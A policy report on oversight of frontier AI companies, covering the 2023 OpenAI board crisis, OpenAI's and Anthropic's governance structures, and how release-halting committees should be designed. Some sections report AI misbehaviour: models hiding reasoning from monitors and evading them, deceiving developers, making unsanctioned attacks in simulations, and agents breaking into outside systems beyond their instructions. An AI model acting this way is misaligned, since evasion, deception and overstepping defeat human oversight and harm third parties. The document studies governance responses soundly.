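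Much of the written case against Altman therefore came from one executive through one director, so agreement about it added little evidence, as when Johnson's Wise Men all heard the same briefing. But the outside directors also had their own complaints. Toner said on the TED AI Show, a podcast, in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Separate incidents that point the same way are better evidence than four people's agreement about one memo. Still, the directors did not put the accusations to Altman and hear his answers before they acted.

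### Secrecy and revolt

On Friday 17 November the four directors told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed, and then announced it. In their statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned that day.

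Toner later defended the secrecy, saying that if Altman had suspected anything, he would have done everything he could to undermine the board. The fear was reasonable, because any one of the four directors could have stopped the plan by changing sides. But secrecy also kept out anyone who could have told them how the staff and Microsoft were likely to react. Kennedy's small Oval Office meeting during the missile crisis had the same weakness, although that secret held. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced.

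Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The merger did not happen. Late on Sunday the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

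On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. Sutskever signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

The letter was strong evidence of what the staff would do, but much weaker evidence about Altman's conduct. Most signatories knew little more than the board's brief statement, and they could see their colleagues signing. They also had money at stake, since they could soon sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could have answered with examples of Altman's lack of candour, but gave almost none in public. They had taken on the burden of proof by dismissing a popular leader, and nobody outside the board could judge whether they had met it.

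Late on Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed in principle that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first, but Altman regained his in March 2024.

No court or shareholder had overruled the directors, and they could legally have held out, but they would then have controlled a company with very few employees. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the company would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. The board had not prepared for the other side's credible threat. That was a fault in the process, but it does not show that the directors were wrong about Altman.

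### Was the dismissal about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. Stokel-Walker reports that the review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

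The directors' own statements are partly consistent with this. That November, Toner wrote that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work and that the issue was the board's ability to supervise the company. Shear said he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job, and that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

The main evidence that safety played a part is the directors' account of what Altman told them about it. According to *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, he told the board in 2022 that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one. Toner and McCauley also argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure to make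 profits.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nothing public suggests that the directors thought a particular model was about to cause a catastrophe, so the review is probably right that they did not dismiss Altman to prevent one. But part-time directors learn about a model's dangers mainly from the company's managers. If they can't rely on the chief executive's reports about safety tests, they can't tell a safe release from a dangerous one, even if the final dispute is about something else. It is uncertain how much this concern influenced each of the four directors, because the successor board commissioned the review and published only a summary, and the former directors have reputations to defend.

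### OpenAI's arrangement since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the corporation's shares. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the corporation (Stokel-Walker).

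The memorandum also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to require changes to safety measures, and to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The second power matters because a group that could only check whether the company had followed its rules could not act on a danger the rules had missed.

An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can intervene after that, so a release goes ahead unless its members act.

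The protection this gives depends on how many members the committee has and how many votes a halt requires. The committee had four members when Fortune (2025) published an Associated Press interview with its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. If a halt needs a majority, three of the four must agree. If each member also independently recognises a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time, as in the earlier examples, the committee would catch 65 per cent of dangerous models. It would catch 92 per cent if two votes were enough. With a fifth member, a majority would still be three votes, and the committee would catch 84 per cent.

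Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation also made him one of its directors and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend. He led research on the same problem at OpenAI until 2021, and was later one of the first trustees of a similar body at Anthropic. He is also a technical adviser at a US government centre that tests AI models, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. Few people have his expertise, and those who do tend to have worked for AI companies, government or both.

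The rest of the Foundation's board is less independent of the business. Taylor chairs the Foundation's board and the company's, and many other directors sit on both. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this overlap makes it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board, an arrangement meant to reduce the problem.

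The agreement could also change. If the structure got in the way of selling shares to the public, one observer quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Who decided about Astra?

The arrangement's first hard cases came in the summer of 2026, with a model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

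OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed in its "Critical" category. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had also paused some of its largest training runs for two weeks, and held back some larger runs for longer, after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It then judged that Astra's new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model, which it did on 3 September.

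The evidence on Astra's safety was mixed. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, the previous model tried to 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Safer behaviour in tests is less reassuring when a model has also become better at hiding what it is doing. The committee's power to halt a release that meets the thresholds could matter in ambiguous cases like this.

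OpenAI does not mention the committee in either document or name the person who approved the release. The members may have studied the evidence and agreed, asked for some of the delays, or merely received a briefing. The public record does not show which of these happened, and each would mean something very different about how well the committee works.

Less than four weeks later OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September and said the model fell short on safety. The decision was costly for a company with eager competitors, and it shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release. It is unknown whether the committee demanded the cancellation. The managers may have decided alone, or they may have expected the committee to object. A committee's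 power to halt a release can influence managers even when the committee doesn't use it, but outsiders cannot then tell whether the power had any effect.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83 a share according to Anthropic (2026). Buyers of those shares have little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its shares into five classes with different rights:

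| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
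| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic created an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to keep some power over the company with people who have no financial interest in it. The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders decide who gets the other three seats through the general vote.

Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how their share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share follows the split among Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

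Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that they must first notify the board's nominating committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. The trust's own power thus helped Daniela Amodei get her seat. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it gives managers time to object.

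At the time of the listing the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four made a career in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Bernanke and Stubbs had joined that year, so half the trustees had had little time to learn about the company.

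The vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to avoid quarrels with its managers, even without owning any shares, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic as a trustee.

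### Three seats, or four?

The trust's main power did not always give it a working majority. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned from the board in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust had still not replaced him in early October, which left its directors with three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. It is unclear whether that rule still applied after the listing.

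An example shows how much one empty seat could matter. Suppose the board is voting on whether to stop a dangerous release, and the three other directors always side with management. If all four of the trust's seats are full, its directors can stop the release only if they all agree, as with OpenAI's four directors in 2023. If each has an independent 70 per cent chance of recognising the danger, all four do so 24 per cent of the time. With one seat empty and the chief executive breaking ties in favour of release, the board never stops it. If all seven directors judged the matter on its merits with the same accuracy, the board would stop the release 87 per cent of the time. It is harsh to assume that three directors always back management, and the trust's directors need not vote as a bloc either. They are Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug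 company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Withholding it might again leave the trust with three seats.

It is also unclear whether the board would vote on a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board such decisions. Narasimhan and Liddell sit on a safety and risk committee, but KSL does not report that it can halt releases the way OpenAI's committee can.

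Accounts of the trust's direct powers differ too. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. loops concludes from the charter that the trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The directors it chose could then presumably try to block them. If loops is right, the trustees influence any single decision indirectly, through directors they chose earlier for other qualities.

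### Who can overrule the trustees?

From the start, Anthropic allowed for the removal of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would rise over time. A paper that Fortune described in June 2026 favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

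The charter contains no such override, according to loops, who concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. In October, neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint, was public. Trustees who might lose their power if they used it would have a reason to be cautious, and the smaller the majority needed to remove them, the stronger that reason would be.

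After the listing, insiders may have the most influence over whether the trust survives. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic, but Zinner reports that their shares carry no general vote. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the managers whom the trust is supposed to check need only persuade their own staff. Employees might refuse, as some joined Anthropic because they were worried about the dangers of AI. But in 2023 more than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees, who also had a lot of money at stake, sided with the chief executive against the board within three days. Stokel-Walker instead emphasises that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

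### A promise dropped and a delay announced

Anthropic has made two important decisions about pausing since the start of 2026. In February it dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became the responsible scaling officer that month. If Anthropic followed that procedure, two founders proposed the change, the directors approved it, and the trustees could only advise. It is unclear how the directors voted or what the trustees thought.

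The second decision, by contrast, was to slow down. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the aim was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the registration statement that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Amodei announced the delay as chief executive, and it is not established whether the board or the trustees asked for it, voted on it or learned of it only afterwards.

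The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to give something up for safety, days after the company had sold shares to the public. It is weak evidence that anybody could have forced them to delay, because the chief executive chose to wait six weeks and could have chosen not to. In February the company had dropped the rule that might have removed that choice.

### A company without such a body

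Meta, which owns Facebook and builds advanced AI, has an ordinary company board with no trust or foundation above it. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 60 per cent of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can choose the directors and replace any who oppose him. Meta's Oversight Board rules on what people may post on its services and has no power over AI releases.

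A committee adds more to such a leader's judgment if it notices different things. Suppose a chief executive deciding alone misses 30 per cent of dangerous models. A second check by a four-person committee that needs three votes to stop a model would reduce that to about 10 per cent, if its members are as accurate as before and judge independently. If the committee shared the chief executive's view half the time because its members relied on the same briefing, the figure would be about 20 per cent.

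## How should an oversight body for frontier AI be designed?

An oversight body that relies on the chief executive's briefing will tend to repeat the chief executive's mistakes, even if it has many members. Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several better arrangements. The experiments on group decisions did not take place in AI companies, so judging these proposals by them requires extrapolation, sometimes a lot of it.

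### What reformers have proposed

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) wrote an early guide, *How to design an AI ethics board*, seven months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. They define an ethics board as a group that promotes ethical behaviour in an organisation. It could advise the directors, review releases, help assess risks or take reports from whistleblowers. They recommend little outright because they think the right design depends on the company.

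An oversight board can sit inside the company or be a separate legal body. An internal board can find out more easily what is going on, but senior managers can disband it at will. An outside board can bind the company by contract, although a company that ignores it faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. Few companies would probably accept such a board. Two early boards failed badly. Google closed its advisory council a week after announcing it, amid protests over some of the members. Nine of the eleven members of a board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

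In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that state corporate law should require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety, modeled on the audit committee of a listed company. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would recommend a set of safety rules to the full board and require periodic audits.

A legal requirement would reach companies whose founders would never volunteer. When Fan and Nguyen wrote, Elon Musk was the sole director of his AI company, xAI. But the committee they propose could only review and recommend, not halt a release. They also describe its task as following AI's risks and benefits to the corporation, which poorly suits a danger that would fall mainly on outsiders.

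Sharma (2026), a member of an OECD expert group on AI risk, focuses in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* on whether a company could afford to stop. He wants boards to settle in advance who can pause a release, what evidence triggers a pause and what must change before work resumes. He also wants anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, and managers who bypass the rules to face consequences. Before approving a launch, he argues, the board should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including its effect on computing bills, customers and executives' pay.

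Planning for a delay reduces the harm done by a false alarm, so a group should stop at a lower risk. In the earlier invented example, the group should have stopped once the risk passed about 1 per cent. If planning halved the harm from a false alarm, that limit would fall to about 0.5 per cent.

### Members, terms and pay

The evidence on size is mostly indirect. Simulations support having about five to seven members, and German companies did worse with larger boards, but those had at least 12 directors. Schuett and colleagues looked at AI ethics boards with between 7 and 22 members and suggest that boards should be larger when they have more work. That makes sense for Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, but a company makes only a few major release decisions a year. Qualified people are also scarce, so five members seems a reasonable choice.

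If a five-member body needs two votes to stop a release and each member is independently right 70 per cent of the time, one vacancy lowers the share of dangerous releases it catches from 97 to 92 per cent. The body could count an empty seat as a vote to stop, which would give everyone a reason to fill it quickly, though no research supports this rule. With one seat empty, the body would then catch 99 per cent of dangerous releases, but it would stop 76 per cent of safe ones, compared with 47 per cent when all five seats are filled.

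Who is appointed to the body probably matters more than how many members it has. Records of American presidents' meetings are fairly strong evidence that advisers' leanings affect decisions, although those meetings were about foreign policy. A company that appoints five optimists makes its threshold for halting harder to reach.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the first members, who would then choose their successors. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and members should never be removed for how they voted. They say less about renewal. Members of Meta's board serve three years and can renew twice, while Anthropic's trustees serve renewable one-year terms. A single longer term would remove the temptation to please whoever decides on renewal, but this argument rests on incentives, since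 no study described here compared single and renewable terms.

The evidence on income is also thin. In the Korean experiment, juniors whose bonus depended on the seniors felt less free to disagree, but they were also outnumbered. Anthropic gives its trustees no financial stake in the company, and Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance. Members could also agree not to work for the company for some years after they leave. Such a rule would have prevented an Anthropic trustee from moving straight into a senior job there in 2026.

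Members also need enough paid time to check the evidence behind a release themselves. Axon's board members did not have it, because they had only two official meetings a year and received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting.

### What the members get to see

The case for independent information rests on some well-known failures, including the *Challenger* launch, the first briefing of Johnson's Wise Men and, by one biographer's account, Altman's reports to OpenAI's board on safety approvals. People remember these cases because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often poorly informed groups avoid serious harm. Jost's comparison of 152 countries is broader evidence that letting agencies check one another helps, though the benefit may be caution rather than better judgement.

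Schuett and colleagues describe how a company's managers could mislead a board without lying, by overemphasising some results, delaying others or burying the important part in a long document. Whistleblowers, by contrast, may be too negative. Schuett and colleagues expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assurance firms, and they advise boards to cross-check several sources.

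A body with its own technical staff could run some tests itself and talk to engineers without their managers present. No experiment in this report has compared bodies with and without such staff. Two side effects seem likely. Teams inside the company may test less carefully if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes, as Schuett and colleagues warn. The staff may also start to campaign, as officials on Britain's Covid-19 Taskforce reportedly did. If the staff wrote their findings before learning what managers recommend, they would be less inclined either to defer to the managers or to oppose them.

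### Rules for stopping

The arithmetic for setting a halting threshold is certain, but its inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured how often a safety expert recognises a dangerous model. In the earlier example, the threshold came out at two votes out of five when a miss is about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, but members with better or worse judgement might need a different threshold.

Schuett and colleagues point out that requiring a high quorum or majority can bias a board towards inaction. At OpenAI, a model would be released if the safety committee could not assemble enough members. A rule that four of five members must approve a release has the same effect as a rule that any two can block it, if all five vote. The rules differ when a member is ill, abstains or gets the papers too late to decide, because under the approval rule the model stays unreleased unless four members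 vote for it.

According to Sharma, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on risk assessments and the plans that follow from them. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. That argument is tempting because any company can say that its rivals would release something similar. Sharma asks who makes sure that these approvals happen before a release.

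The best support for setting criteria early is a single case from rocketry, the dispute before the *Challenger* launch. An existing temperature limit did not settle that dispute because NASA and its contractor disagreed about which part of the rocket the limit covered. An AI company's criteria should therefore specify the test, the safeguards switched on during it, who runs it and the score that counts as a failure.

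Written criteria may not cover every danger, so the body also needs discretion to stop a model that meets them, as OpenAI's committee has. Managers can also rewrite criteria that become inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. If changes needed the body's consent and applied only to later models, managers could not loosen a rule to release a finished model.

### Dissent, outside review and publicity

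Real disagreement before a discussion helps groups find answers that nobody held at the start, according to several laboratory studies. It is much less certain that written dissents help. The closest evidence is 't Hart's experiment with students playing prison administrators, in which groups that would have to answer for their decisions took fewer risks. Written reasons might have a similar effect, but they could also push members towards voting to stop whenever in doubt, because people are more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for a needless delay. Requiring reasons from both sides would make the record fairer.

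Outside review helps most when reviewers make different mistakes from the group. Experiments on averaging estimates support this strongly, though mainly for questions with a checkable answer. An auditor who reads the company's own test results may share its errors. Schuett and colleagues say that a second audit on the ethics board's behalf would cost a lot and add little if the company already hires a firm to audit a model. The oversight body should spend its money on tests that the company has not run. Periodic audits like those Fan and Nguyen want would usefully show whether the company follows its procedures, but they would not settle whether a particular model is safe.

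Public reporting has less evidence behind it than the other design choices. A short report could give the votes, the range of estimates and any conditions, while leaving out details that would help attackers. Such a report would have shown what OpenAI's committee did about Astra. Axon's board published two annual reports, and its members made their strongest protest by resigning publicly. This shows that members without a veto can use publicity to put pressure on a company, but not that publicity improves a group's judgment.

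### One release decision, step by step

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company's five-member oversight body agreed on three rules a year earlier. First, each member estimates the chance that the model, with its safeguards on, will contribute within a year to an attack that shuts down a hospital network or a power grid. Second, anyone whose final estimate is above 1 per cent votes to stop the release. Third, two votes stop it for up to 90 days.

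Three weeks before a decision, the oversight body's own staff send its five members a briefing that separates what the staff tested themselves, what the company told them and what nobody has tested. Each member then studies a different part of the evidence, which makes it less likely that all five will make the same mistake. But groups tend to neglect facts that only one member knows, so before the meeting each member writes down the facts the others lack, along with a private estimate.

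| Member | Fact that only this member has | First estimate | Final estimate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outside testers got past the misuse filter in two days | 2.5% | 4% | Stop |
| B | Monitoring was off during a third of the company's tests | 0.5% | 2% | Stop |
| C | Many hospitals take months to install security fixes | 0.8% | 0.9% | Release |
| D | The company can withdraw the model within an hour | 0.3% | 0.6% | Release |
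| E | A similar model from a rival has caused no serious incident | 0.5% | 0.8% | Release |

The first estimates average 0.92 per cent and only A's is above the limit, so an immediate vote would have released the model. The secretary keeps the estimates sealed, because a group that sees its majority early tends to settle on it. Each member then presents their own facts and answers questions about them, with the chair speaking last. The facts stay on a screen, sorted by whether they make the model look safer or more dangerous. A and B turn out to have found two parts of one problem. The filter is weak, and the tests would have missed some of what happened when it failed. B changes sides, and the other three become a little more worried.

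The final estimates average 1.66 per cent. Under majority rule the model would still be released by three votes to two, but under the two-vote rule two votes are enough to stop it. Combining the 1 per cent limit with a low number of votes builds in caution twice, and will produce more false alarms than either would alone. A body might accept that when the estimates are this uncertain and a stop lasts at most 90 days, but the combination would be hard to justify for a permanent ban.

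C, D and E, who are the majority, write the dissents. Each says what evidence would have changed his or her mind. Under the order to stop, the company must strengthen the filter, repeat the tests with monitoring on, and let outside testers attack the result for a month.

Members also forecast smaller events that will soon be settled. Before the new tests, B puts the chance that the outside testers will beat the new filter at 70 per cent and D puts it at 20. If they do beat it, B's Brier score is 0.18 and D's is 1.28, where lower is better. After a few dozen such questions the body would know whose forecasts deserve more weight. Forecasting tournaments worked the same way, so the evidence for this is good, but it does not cover the main question. If the model is later released and nothing terrible happens, that favours D's estimate of 0.6 per cent over A's 4 per cent by odds of only 1.04 to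 1. Even twenty such releases would favour D by only about 2 to 1.

### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of doing too much

Critics of oversight bodies usually expect them to do too little, since investors, founders and staff with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that "guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission, may also do too much. They know of only three companies that took investors' money and gave guardians a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk also answer to a trust or foundation, but one whose goals depend on the company's profits.

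When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission and the brand's integrity to a separate board. Independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and elected their own successors. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their arguments in private. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open in 2008.

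In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided to end sales in the West Bank and other territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. The company announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner, Avi Zinger. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, so the directors had helped to bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

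Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for cases where guardians harm investors and defeat their own mission. They include OpenAI's 2023 crisis because investors nearly lost everything and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left.

The comparison has weaknesses. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Two failures among three companies is also a very small sample, as he and Reiter acknowledge, and one of the failures came after twenty fairly quiet years.

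The boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI each took a step they could not sustain. Ben & Jerry's board could announce the end of a licence, but Unilever could still reach its own deal with Zinger. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the staff. A body that can delay one model for 90 days has a more limited power and less reason to take a drastic step, though this inference comes from only two cases.

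### Should investors have a kill switch?

Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, which lets a large majority of stockholders remove the guardians without the guardians' consent. They expect the threat of removal to keep guardians reasonable, but concede that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. They doubt that investors would use the switch when humanity was really in danger, because most would not strongly oppose the guardians then, and the rest might fear public criticism or government intervention.

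That answer works when the danger is obvious, but then managers would probably stop too. Guardians matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, and in those cases investors can sincerely think them unreasonable. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the two-vote rule stopped about 48 dangerous plans and 448 safe ones, so nine in ten of its halts were false alarms. Investors who judged the guardians by that record would want to remove them, even though the rule gave the lowest total loss when a miss was a hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

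A kill switch can also make guardians hesitate even if no one uses it. Anthropic's lawyers anticipated part of this objection in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explaining that the required majority rises over time partly because the need for commitment grows as the technology becomes more powerful. Since Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic has sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that the switch has passed largely from outside investors to the founders and employees. Outside investors would find it hard to defend the trust in court. Sharma reports that to enforce the trust agreement, they must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The trustees can also enforce it.

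The Ben & Jerry's case is still a good reason not to make guardians irremovable. A slower check on them would address much of the concern. At OpenAI, according to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove a third of the company's directors in any 12 months. An oversight body could have a similar rule, provided that removing members never lifts a halt already in force. Investors could then remove guardians who kept misusing their power, but could not get a model released by dismissing the people who stopped it.

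### Should public authorities decide instead?

Even a perfect oversight body governs only one company. Fried and Reiter point out that rivals without guardians will take on the profitable projects that companies with them give up. Suppose five companies each build a similarly dangerous model, and each has an oversight body with an 84 per cent chance of stopping it, like the majority of five in the earlier example. The chance that at least one model is released is nearly 60 per cent. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, and a company cannot fix it by improving its own committee.

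Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that governments should decide which models are safe to release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task. Jackson gives the company credit but calls it "idiotic" to rely on companies to keep making such choices. Some customers said they would switch to a competitor, and companies that are behind have even more reason to take risks. He also says OpenAI apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data.

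Government testers can find serious problems in AI models. On 28 September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the earlier Astra, which had been on sale for more than three weeks, had made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. In these simulations it had invented identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to software projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Under the licensing system Jackson wants, a government could have weighed such results before the release.

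Moving the decision to a public authority would not remove the problems of small groups. Public officials approved the Bay of Pigs invasion and the *Challenger* launch, and a few ministers decided much of Britain's pandemic policy. Officials have no shares to protect, but they may be influenced by a minister's wishes, an election or competition with another country. A public panel would need its own staff, private estimates and recorded dissents as much as a company's committee does. It would also recruit from the same small pool of experts, some of whom, like Paul Christiano, already advise both a company and a government.

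Requiring approval from both a company body and a public one could catch more dangerous models if the two rely on different evidence. If each misses 16 per cent of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, about 3 per cent get past both. If the public body repeats the company's conclusion half the time because it is reading the company's tests, about 9 per cent get past both. Requiring both approvals would also block more safe models. If each body wrongly stops 16 per cent of them, the two together would stop about 30 per cent when their mistakes are independent.

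The argument for a public authority is therefore strongest where it has the legal power to cover every company and the means to run its own tests. It could also require companies to have competent oversight bodies of their own, much as Fan and Nguyen propose. Companies would still need these because licensing a model's release comes too late to prevent some dangers. The agents that got into Australian government data were operating without officials' knowledge, and a company can train a model and use it internally for months before asking for permission to sell it.
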